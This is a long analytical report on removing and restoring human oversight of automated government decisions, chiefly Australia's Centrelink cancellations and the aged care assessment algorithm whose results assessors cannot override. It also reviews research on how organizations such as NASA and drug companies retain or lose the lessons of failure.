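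Five organizations that advise DEWR on the framework opposed the decision. In a joint statement published in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they said the department had not shown how its processes would prevent more unlawful decisions, and warned that people routinely waited more than three hours on the phone line for disputing penalties. ACOSS, one of the five, objected that the Digital Protections Framework was still missing. According to *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, declined to say she had confidence in the system and had earlier called its legality a matter for the secretary.

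The Antipoverty Centre also said the restarted cancellations would happen without human oversight. DEWR's guidance for decision-makers suggests people have some role, but Duggan did not promise that an officer would consider each case before the system cancelled the payment. In August he announced "enhanced human decision making" only for the penalties that remained paused. The department's earlier promise had seemed to cover every cancellation for failing to meet mutual obligations, although the department had agreed to remove automation only "where required by law".

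The restarted rule affects many more people than the one behind the scandal. The five organizations report more than 80,000 cancellations under it in one year before the pause, compared with 985 cancellations for repeated failures in 27 months. Economic Justice Australia, which represents welfare lawyers, estimates that the government has illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. Anderson noted the concerns about this rule but did not decide whether those cancellations were lawful.

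Some of these people lost nothing, because they had found work and no longer needed the benefit. Others may have been in serious trouble. The Greens argued in *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) that someone who has not responded for four weeks may be in the hospital or have lost their home. A computer that registers only the missed deadline treats both groups alike, whereas an officer could check for recent wages and try to call the person.

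Such a check would not need a large staff. At 20 minutes each, 80,000 reviews would take about 17 people working 1,600 hours a year. If every case took an hour because officers had to make several calls, the agencies would need about 50 people. Reviewing the penalties due to resume in early 2027 would take fewer. If reported failures return to their earlier level and officers accept as many excuses as before, officers will have to decide whether to penalize someone about 500 times a month.

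## Australian aged care: the power to override removed after Robodebt

A month before Australia's employment department promised job seekers more human decision-making, another department took a comparable decision away from people. Trained assessors still examine every older person who applies for government-funded help at home, but since November 1, 2025, an algorithm has set the amount. Neither the assessors nor the officials who sign off their work can change it.

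### From answers to a funding level

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing runs Support at Home, which replaced an older program called Home Care Packages and has eight funding levels instead of four. It uses the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to place people on these levels. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an account of a Senate hearing, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describe the process:

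1. An assessor visits or telephones the person and asks about their health and circumstances. This can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone.
2. The assessor enters the answers and can add notes in free text.
3. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. A separate one assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.
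4. An assessment delegate, the official who formally makes the decision, checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and signs off the result.
5. The assessor writes a support plan that explains which services the person can use.

The algorithm that sets the funding level follows fixed rules, according to the national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that these rules are based on experts' estimates of how much support a person with given answers would need. The tool also combines 11 assessment instruments, each with its own error rate. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people, though many of the errors would be too small to change anyone's funding level.

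Near a boundary, however, a small error can cost a person a lot of funding. Kathy Eagar, an aged care researcher, gave the Senate inquiry an example of two people whose needs were identical except for a single point on the tool's functional score. One was placed on level 5, worth about A$41,000 a year, and the other on level 8, worth about A$80,000. Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, reports this example and Eagar's estimate that only about 20% of the tool's 622 questions affect the result.

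The free-text notes do not affect the algorithm's result either. Officials told the Senate that the notes help assessors write the support plan, but that feeding them into the algorithm was not practical. If an assessor learns something that fits none of the scored questions, they can use it to advise the person, but it will not change the person's funding or wait.

Independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if the delegate could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an official in the department, called the role a check and balance. She said the delegate's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the information in it accurately described the person. Because the delegate has authority over the answers but cannot change the result, the role would probably fail the British regulator's draft test of meaningful involvement, which requires the power to alter the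 decision.

### When the override disappeared

The department began work on prototypes of the tool in 2020, and its early versions had an override. In 2022 the department ran a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people and could override the tool. Officials told the Senate that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove this power. The table shows that decision alongside the aftermath of Robodebt.

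| Date | Aged care assessments | Robodebt and later inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Assessors in the trial can override the tool | The government sets up the royal commission |
| July 2023 | | The commission reports |
| November 2023 | | The government accepts its recommendations, in full or in principle |
| By May 2024 | The government decides to remove the override | |
| November 2024 | Parliament passes the new Aged Care Act | The government lists the commission's proposals on automated decisions as unfinished |
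| May 2025 | A guide still tells assessors they can adjust results | |
| August 2025 | | The ombudsman reports on unlawful cancellations of job seekers' benefits |
| November 1, 2025 | The tool's results become binding | |

The government therefore made the decision within about ten months of the commission's report, but many assessors learned of it much later. According to HelloCare (2025), a news site for the aged care sector, the May 2025 guide stated that assessors could accept or adjust the tool's results, and the tool had buttons for doing so. Emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that officials were still agreeing on bullet points about the override on October 14, 2025, less than three weeks before the launch. HelloCare (2026) reported that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped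 design the tool, called the final system a betrayal of the group's intentions.

The ban on overrides was also hard to find in the law. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) told Parliament in March that the rule cited in the department's user guide did not mention overriding. Scarr, who sits on the committee that scrutinizes such rules, said that nothing put before it had suggested a ban. But a rule that prescribes how to calculate a funding level can exclude overrides without mentioning them, and the ombudsman later accepted that the law gave assessors no power to replace the result. The aged care software followed the law, unlike the job-seeker software, which left out a discretion that the law gave officers.

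### The case for a binding result

The government's main argument is consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate that people with similar clinical needs had received very different support under the old system, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors had put 20% to 25% of people with packages on the highest level, but in some jurisdictions they had put as many as 60% there. Differences in need could hardly explain a gap that large. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), aged care minister Sam Rae said fairness required applying the same rules to everyone.

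The government also had limited money to distribute. Pugh said that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion that had built up unspent in the old program. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people can also leave money unspent when they cannot find a provider with available staff. Rae added in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) that some people had waited ten months just for an assessment. The new tool might shorten that wait, but that is no reason to forbid overrides, because the assessor has already finished the interview when the result appears.

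In most of the earlier episodes, organizations cut human review to save on staff or to move faster. The Australian government already pays for the reviewers, under five-year assessment contracts worth $1.5 billion that it awarded in December 2024. Letting them override the tool would add little to that bill, but the extra care they would approve could cost a great deal.

Rae said the Senate's bill to restore the override would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and delay access to care by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, called these claims unsubstantiated. Moving one person from level 5 to level 8 costs about $39,000 a year, so $6 billion would pay for about 154,000 such increases for a year. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The estimate makes sense only if it covers many years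 or assumes that assessors would raise funding very often.

Binding results also deprive the department of evidence. If assessors could override the tool and had to give reasons, the department could compare override rates between regions and find both lenient assessors and faults in the scoring. Officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. An assessor who thinks a result is too low may also be tempted to change an answer, which would be harder to detect than an override.

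In response to doubts about accuracy, the department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and says that the 2024–25 assessments informed changes to the funding algorithm. Yet Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports evidence to a Senate hearing that the department never trialed the algorithm before the rollout. The two accounts may be compatible, since the department could have tested whether the questions work in an interview without testing whether the final formula gives people the right funding. The ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

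### Complaints and requests for review

People assessed under the new system soon began to object. By early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests for review, about ten times as many a month as in 2024–25, when it received 170 all year. Some of the increase may reflect publicity or the larger sums at stake, and the total may include disputes about decisions other than funding levels. Even so, if assessments continued at the previous year's pace, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review.

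Officials told the Senate hearing that the department had completed 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. Weisenberger took the low rate as a sign that a refusal almost always stands. But later figures from Liao show that this kind of percentage is misleading, because it includes requests that nobody decided on their merits.

| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
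| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not listed | 65 |
| Total finalized | 606 |

The department changed 22% of all finalized decisions, but 59% of those it affirmed or changed. Counting all 65 decisions with no listed outcome as affirmed would lower the second rate to 46%. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a strong case, so these rates do not apply to everyone the tool has assessed, but they do show that many of the disputed decisions were wrong or rested on incomplete answers. The reviewers presumably corrected the answers and not the scoring, since the law also makes the algorithm's result binding.

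Advocates reported problems that corrected answers might not solve. MND Australia, which represents people with motor neurone disease, said the tool had placed people with the disease at every funding level. Their needs differ with the stage of the disease, so a spread of levels is not in itself an error. The greater danger is that someone's condition worsens faster than they move up the queue. On June 3, 2026, the government announced a priority route for people with the disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to identify such cases as urgent.

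Other applicants died while waiting for funding. John Wilson died in late April 2026, three weeks before his funding arrived, SBS News reported. The government then began a rapid review of how the tool sets priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review would not consider human oversight.

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers earn more when their clients receive more funding, so they are not neutral. But the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which doesn't have the same financial interest, has made similar complaints.

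### The Senate bill and the government's concession

In June 2026, opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. The Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the department used the tool, and let anyone assessed since November 1, 2025 seek a backdated reassessment.

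Under that description, assessors could raise a result but not lower it. This protects applicants, but overrides could only increase costs and could not correct overpayments. The right to reassessment might explain part of the delay Rae predicted, because many people who already had a result could rejoin the queue.

The Senate passed the bill on July 2, 2026, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. It then needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and Ruston urged the government to bring it to a vote. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it in the House. The bill had not become law by late November, when a Senate committee was still calling for legislation to create the power.

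Facing defeat in the Senate, Rae said that morning that the government would draft legislation to let delegates send a case to the head of the department, who would have discretion over the result. He expected this to affect only a "small number of people" whose needs the tool did not capture well. A few days earlier, the department had begun letting delegates return an assessment to the assessor if it contained a clear input error, but the algorithm still determined the result.

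Ruston argued that the concession amounted to admitting that the tool did not work. Craig Gear, head of the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called it a step in the right direction but said it was unclear how people would appeal or how the new route would account for changing needs.

### The ombudsman's report of October 2026

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026 (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). He published his report, *Automation and Oversight in Aged Care*, on October 26. Anderson concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and he considered it unsatisfactory that nobody could turn to human judgment where appropriate.

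Anderson also objected that the public could not see how the tool turned answers into results, and wrote that without more openness it was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on October 6, less than three weeks before his report. He welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. If they cannot, applicants will find it hard to tell whether a low funding level comes from a wrong answer, which a reviewer can correct, or from the scoring itself.

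According to Weisenberger, Anderson concluded that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". Anderson was judging whether the department had given people grounds for trust. He did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or measure how often people received a wrong one, so his report does not establish that the results were unfair or provide a way to estimate how many people would gain from an override.

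He recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its own plan for complex cases. The table compares the three proposals.

| Proposal | Who could change the result | In which cases | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | A qualified assessor | The tool has underestimated needs or priority | Passed the Senate but not law |
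| Ombudsman's recommendation | An assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | Noted by the department |
| Government's route | The head of the department, after a delegate refers the case | Exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |

The three differ most in how close the decision-maker is to the applicant. The assessor has talked to the person, and the delegate works from a completed assessment. The head of the department, or someone acting for them, would see only the cases a delegate chose to pass on. Having one office make all the decisions could keep them consistent across the country, but it would also let the department control costs by defining "exceptional" narrowly.

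Staff numbers should not limit how many cases are reviewed. If delegates referred 5% of 200,000 assessments a year and each took two hours, the office would need about 13 people working 1,600 hours a year. If it receives only a few hundred cases, the criteria are a more likely cause than a lack of time.

The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to release the findings by mid-2027. The reviewers could answer the question Anderson left open by having experienced clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, and then comparing the clinicians' assessments with those results.

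In an interim report in late November 2026, the Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. It also found that flawed scoring was delaying care and forcing people into hospitals or residential homes too early, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). That finding goes well beyond Anderson's, and measuring these effects would require comparing similar people who received different levels of funding. Yesil Science also points out that an override would not repair the scoring. Assessors would have to notice each bad result, and people whose assessors missed one would still receive too little.

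### What the royal commission had recommended

Anderson found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. The first was that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of the process, and that agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. The second was to set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

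These recommendations would have helped aged care applicants, but they would not have guaranteed that anyone could override the algorithm. A department could publish and explain every rule and offer a review, yet still bind both the assessor and the reviewer to the algorithm's result. The commission's recommendations on automation responded to a scheme that hid an unlawful calculation from the people it harmed. When a lawful calculation gives some people the wrong result, openness makes the error easier to find but does not by itself correct it.

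The commission also wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions across federal agencies. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024, but it remains a proposal. Parliament has enacted a narrower duty in a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. From December 10, 2026, organizations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or help make using personal information, but the amendment does not entitle anyone to a human decision.

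The government probably still had Robodebt in mind when it removed the override, since it had set up the royal commission and made the decision within months of accepting the recommendations. The health department's assessors had discretion all along under the old program, so the department was not undoing human review that it had restored after an earlier failure. Officials had come to see that discretion as a cause of unfairness.

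The health department also avoided several of Robodebt's faults. Its assessors collect evidence about each person, the funding rules have a legal basis, and someone talks to every applicant, so ministers could believe they had built something quite different. Rae defends the tool largely on the grounds that a person always carries out the assessment. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt because assessors who disagree with the result cannot change it. The comparison is fair on that point, though Robodebt took money from people without a legal basis and the aged care tool does not.

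The ombudsman's August 2025 report on job seekers, published three months before the aged care launch, might have prompted a second look at the aged care system. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) presented the report's recommendations as lessons for all agencies. But the central advice was to keep automated systems in line with law and policy and to test them regularly, and the aged care software already matched the rules. The lack of an override was a policy choice, which officials told the Senate the government itself had made.

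The best explanation is therefore that ministers understood the lesson narrowly and the health department did not make it a working requirement. Ministers had accepted general recommendations, but nobody outside the department was responsible for applying them to a new system before it started. A monitoring body of the kind the commission proposed could have asked in 2024 why the override was being removed. Instead, Anderson began investigating five months after the tool's results became binding, when hundreds of people had already asked for a review. The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, is also moving toward computer-generated budgets, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*.

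## Research on whether organizations keep the lessons of failure

Australia's government accepted the Robodebt commission's recommendations in November 2023. By May 2024, it had decided to remove the override from aged care assessments. Researchers have looked for similar lapses in federal agencies, drug companies and space programs. They mostly find that organizations change after a serious failure and that the changes later weaken, but they disagree about how quickly. None of their studies follows human review of automated decisions over many years, so the evidence comes mainly from other kinds of safeguards.

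### What remains when public attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how Americans gain and lose interest in a problem. They start out barely aware of it, then become alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it. Once they realize how much a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines. The problem then gets less attention than at the peak, but usually more than at the start.

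Downs relied on his own impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea against 2,071 cases in which the United States government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a decade of intense activity, after which activity fell, but not to its old level. In five areas, including defense and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

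A new agency has staff who want to keep their jobs and clients who want to keep their benefits, so it can outlive the public attention that led to it. By the same reasoning, a reversal has a better chance of lasting if lawmakers put it into a statute before attention moves on, as Michigan's lawmakers did in 2016. But counting organizations is a crude way to measure what they do, because a policy can change while the organization in charge of it stays the same, as Peters and Hogwood acknowledge. A review office could likewise keep its name while its staff review fewer cases.

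### Drug companies after a serious error

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argue that companies swing back and forth between safety and other goals. They developed this theory from two space shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. Such errors could lead a company to withdraw a drug for safety reasons, or regulators to refuse a new drug or require a new boxed warning on a label.

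After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials. These effects weakened over time. The researchers attribute the forgetting to staff turnover, new executives, reorganizations, pressure from investors and long periods without a serious error. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, Polidoro also blames fading attention from the press and public, and the false sense of security that comes from having prevented a repeat.

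Patents and trials show where a company puts its effort, but not how safe its drugs are. Some of the decline may have been reasonable, since a company that has finished the extra trials it needed can return to other work. But the study covers every company that introduced an approved drug in the United States during those years, including the 98 that had no serious error, so its finding does not depend on a few notorious firms.

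### What became of NASA's reforms

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission blamed a faulty joint in a booster rocket, as well as poor communication and a "silent" safety system at NASA, the American space agency. NASA reorganized the program in response. When a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003, investigators examined what had happened to those reforms. The table is based on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

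| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| After 1986 | NASA moves shuttle management from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters and creates a central safety office |
| September 1988 | Shuttle flights resume |
| Early 1991 | NASA sets out to save 3% to 5% of the shuttle budget each year, in response to a view that it had overreacted to Challenger |
| 1991 to 1994 | NASA's own shuttle staff falls from 4,031 to 2,959 |
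| March 1995 | An advisory committee calls the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommends a smaller safety organization |
| February 1996 | Shuttle management returns to Johnson |
| Early 2000 | NASA's leaders accept that the staff needs rebuilding and soon begin hiring |

The central safety office was weak from the beginning. The commission had wanted it to have direct authority over safety throughout NASA, but each space flight center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director, so NASA never fully carried out this reform. NASA also moved shuttle management to headquarters, where it stayed for about ten years.

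Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, opposed moving management back to Johnson. He pointed out that NASA had gone ten years without an accident under the new arrangement, and he resigned when he lost the argument. The advisory committee had concluded from the same record that the shuttle needed less oversight. An agency that restores human review can face the same dispute once errors become rare, because a good record can be taken as evidence either that the review works or that it is no longer needed.

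The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that, by the eve of the accident, several practices from the time of Challenger "had returned to NASA", including schedule pressure and too little concern when equipment behaved unexpectedly.

NASA also reduced its inspections, and its inspectors lost much of their practical authority. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Marshall Space Flight Center cut its government inspection points by 72%, from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. The Kennedy Space Center cut its mandatory inspections by more than 80%. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors there recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections where they could have rejected work, or about one in 7,000. The board considered this rate improbably low. Witnesses said that managers discouraged rejections and told inspectors to settle problems with the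 contractor, which left no record.

The board considered these problems unrelated to the loss of Columbia, so they are evidence that the safeguards weakened, but not that this caused the accident. Some of the cuts may have been sensible. NASA had based the smaller program on an analysis of past risks, and staff told the board that some remaining inspections were unnecessary. But they also said the list of inspections left out many critical items, and NASA did not routinely review it.

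The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not expect the loss of Columbia to have a more lasting effect than the loss of Challenger. It had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

### Rocket launches and a statistical dispute

Madsen and Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They found that organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, after one year the organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

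The percentages come from a statistical model that estimates how much past launches still affect the chance of success as time passes, not from tests of what the engineers remembered. If organizations lose the same share every year, 56% of a failure's lesson remains after five years, half after about six, and 31% after ten. Lessons from failure can last much longer than lessons from success and still fade within a decade, which fits the drug company study and NASA's experience.

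A failed launch is also unusually hard to miss. When a rocket explodes or a satellite never reaches orbit, engineers start looking for the cause at once. A benefits agency can make thousands of wrong decisions before anyone notices, so its staff get fewer reminders of why they check them.

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, question the method behind such results. Researchers commonly estimate the chance of failure from an organization's running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder applied this method to 1,000 simulated attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure. Nothing in the simulation could learn, yet the method indicated that past failures reduced the chance of later failure.

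The error arises because an organization has only successes between one failure and the next. Each new failure therefore comes at the point in that run of attempts when the total of successes is highest. This makes successes seem to raise the risk of failure, and each failure seem to bring it back down. Running totals also distort the usual test of statistical significance. In the simulations, the test found an effect close to half the time, when it should have done so only 5% of the time.

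Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants with a different method, looking at how the result of one operation affected the next few. They found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. In some versions of the analysis, one failure made another more likely.

They list the rocket study among those that used the standard method but did not reanalyze its data, and additional terms in its model might reduce the error. The 89% figure may therefore be right, but it is too uncertain to use for predicting how long a reversal will last. The transplant result is also limited, because it covers only the next few operations, while a reform such as a new review unit is supposed to work for years.

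### After an organization withdraws an algorithm

Studies of abandoned algorithms are closer to the subject, but they usually don't cover what happens after the system is abandoned. This is true of both the 2022 list by Redden and colleagues and the 2024 study by Johnson and colleagues.

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, used news reports, court records and official statements to build timelines of 43 disputes. They found that early victories were often "partial or fragile". Organizations appealed, delayed, made exceptions for individual complainants or brought in similar systems later.

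Pi and colleagues' longest example comes from Idaho, which used a formula to set people's Medicaid budgets. When recipients challenged cuts to their support, the state claimed the formula was a trade secret. The recipients then argued that they had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the formula. Idaho still had not fully carried out the settlement in 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began. Pi and colleagues conclude that campaigners should treat enforcement as a separate stage and plan for years of monitoring after a win.

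Some organizations returned to human judgment in the same year their automated decisions failed. In 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm that had set students' A-level grades, which universities use for admission, and used teachers' assessments instead. The harm was obvious, the government was clearly responsible, and teachers who knew the students could replace the software immediately. The case shows how fast an organization can restore human judgment when people who can make the decisions are still in place, but it is weak evidence about whether the change lasts, because the government only had to settle one year's grades.

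The 2024 and 2026 studies agree that abandoned systems can return in another form. Pi and colleagues drew many of their cases from Johnson and colleagues, so this agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes six kinds of residue that a system can leave after an organization turns it off: damaged trust, unsettled responsibility, lost human skill, distorted data, altered procedures, and continuing disadvantage for the people the system harmed. The data and procedures matter most for the quality of restored review. A risk label that software put in someone's file can still influence an employee who opens it years later. Staff may also keep using the system's categories because they have become normal practice. The Dutch benefits agency dealt with such residue when it deleted old markers that sent people's applications for manual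 checks.

Frimpong's other main example shows how little outsiders can usually learn. From 2014 to 2017, Amazon developed a tool that gave job applicants one to five stars. The tool had learned from past hiring, which had favored men, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon gave up the project, but no independent account describes how its recruiters worked afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence on the recruiters is an inference.

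### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Restored review helps only if reviewers can recognize a wrong result. Green concludes from a wide range of studies that they usually cannot. People tend to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and to overlook problems that the system has not flagged. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces this deference but does not eliminate it. Explaining how an algorithm reached its result has not reliably helped, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong advice more.

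A high override rate does not prove that human review is good, because reviewers who disagree with the system can make decisions worse. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

A Wisconsin case illustrates Green's warning that human oversight can give a false sense of security. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk when sentencing, partly because they were free to disagree with it. The court required a written warning about the tool's weaknesses. It also upheld the sentence in question because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning, since the score is useless if it changes no sentences,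 but if it does change them, it raises the concerns that judges' freedom to disagree was supposed to settle.

Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who check a system's results. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked more carefully, but their superiors had chosen the software.

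Human review has worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of possible child neglect and staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation that Green cites found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. Their supervisors had full discretion over these decisions. In some experiments, people also used algorithms better when they were asked to make a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's suggestion. An agency could adopt this practice cheaply, though each case would take longer.

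Many of the discouraging results concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A reviewer who has roughly the same information as a more accurate algorithm will often make its result worse by changing it. Someone checking a welfare debt, by contrast, can get information the software lacked by asking for a payslip or telephoning the claimant. This is how Australian officers spared many job seekers a penalty. Green's evidence is therefore a strong argument against asking staff to second-guess a score, as Dutch reviewers had to do without knowing what it was based on, but a much weaker one against letting them gather new facts.

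Green's 2022 review mainly covers risk scores and older decision aids. Deference to more accurate systems may be harder to overcome, since a reviewer who almost always finds the computer right has less reason to look closely.

### The loss of reviewing skill

Reviewers may also return less capable than when they left. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony" of automation: when machines take over the routine work, people get less practice but must still handle the difficult cases. Both Green and Frimpong rely on this argument. Frimpong adds that turning off a system does not bring back experienced staff, their unwritten knowledge or their confidence.

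This is plausible, but neither measured reviewers' skills before and after automation. NASA's experience is more direct evidence that expertise is slow to return, although the agency lost people to budget cuts rather than software. After years of buyouts and a hiring freeze, studies found "serious skill imbalances and an overtaxed core workforce". HMRC had a similar shortage when it expanded its child benefit checks.

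Staff turnover can quickly erase an agency's knowledge of how to check decisions. Imagine, for example, that 15% of reviewers leave each year and their replacements never learn to do the checks because software now does them. After four years, about as long as Robodebt ran, 52% of the original reviewers remain, and after ten years only 20% do. Those who stayed will also be out of practice. An agency can put its old reviewers back to work if it reverses course within months, but after a decade it has to train almost everyone again.

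### The cases that leave a record

Most of what the public knows about lost lessons comes from investigations of disasters. The shuttle Atlantis also lost a piece of insulating foam in the year before the Columbia accident. The foam damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and there was little follow-up, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). If Columbia had landed safely too, the public would probably have heard much less about NASA's cuts to inspections.

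Published investigations can make restored human review seem to fade much more often than it does. Suppose 100 agencies restore review after a scandal. Ten years later, 60 still do it properly and 40 have let it fade. New scandals expose 10 of those 40, and auditors examine 2 of the successful 60. Someone who reads every published investigation will find that review had faded in 10 of 12 cases, or 83%, although the true rate is 40%.

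Relying on the agencies' own statements creates the opposite bias, because agencies announce reforms but rarely disclose that reviewers now have half as much time. The 30 agencies in the example whose review faded without a scandal would look the same as those that kept it.

Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their cases lean toward disputes that attracted publicity. Organizations can also hide failures from themselves. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of the failures in their organizations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted treating 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Edmondson concluded that many failures go unreported and nobody learns from them.

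The studies of drug companies, rocket launches and federal organizations largely avoid this problem because they include uneventful cases as well as famous ones. A comparable study of human review would have to choose its agencies before anyone knew how their reforms turned out, then collect the same figures from each agency every year.

### How to measure whether review lasts

Four yearly figures would show most of what happens to a reversal: coverage, the minutes reviewers spend on each case, the share of reviewed cases in which they override the system, and the error rate in a random sample of all final decisions. No single figure is enough, as the example of two invented agencies shows. Both agencies begin with the figures in the first column.

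| Measure | First year | Agency A, five years later | Agency B, five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Minutes per reviewed case | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Reviewed cases in which staff override the system | 12% | 12% | 1% |
| Errors in a random sample of all decisions | 3% | 1% | 6% |

Agency A reviews far fewer cases, but its decisions have become more accurate, so its reversal has lasted. Agency B reviews as many cases as ever, but its reviewers barely look at them and errors have doubled.

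The override rate is the hardest of the four to interpret. A fall from 12% to 1% could mean that the software has improved, that reviewers have started to defer to it, or that managers have discouraged them from objecting, as witnesses described at Kennedy. The random sample helps distinguish these explanations. If errors have also fallen, the software probably improved, but if they have risen, reviewers are missing or accepting mistakes they used to correct.

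The people who check the sample should decide each case before they see the original result, since otherwise they may defer to it too. They should also be able to contact the person concerned, because a file with a missing payslip can look correct to someone who only rereads it. They should count wrongful accusations separately from wrongful payments, because the total could stay stable while one rose sharply and the other fell.

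To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6%, an agency would need to check about 750 decisions in each of the two years it compares. At 40 minutes each, the checks would take about 500 hours a year, less than a third of one employee's time. The agency would need larger samples to detect smaller changes or to track each kind of error separately.

Managers could also measure reviewers' skill and deference to the system by slipping a few cases with known answers into their ordinary work, including some that the system got wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of these planted errors one year and 50% a few years later, their review has weakened, even if coverage and time per case have not changed.
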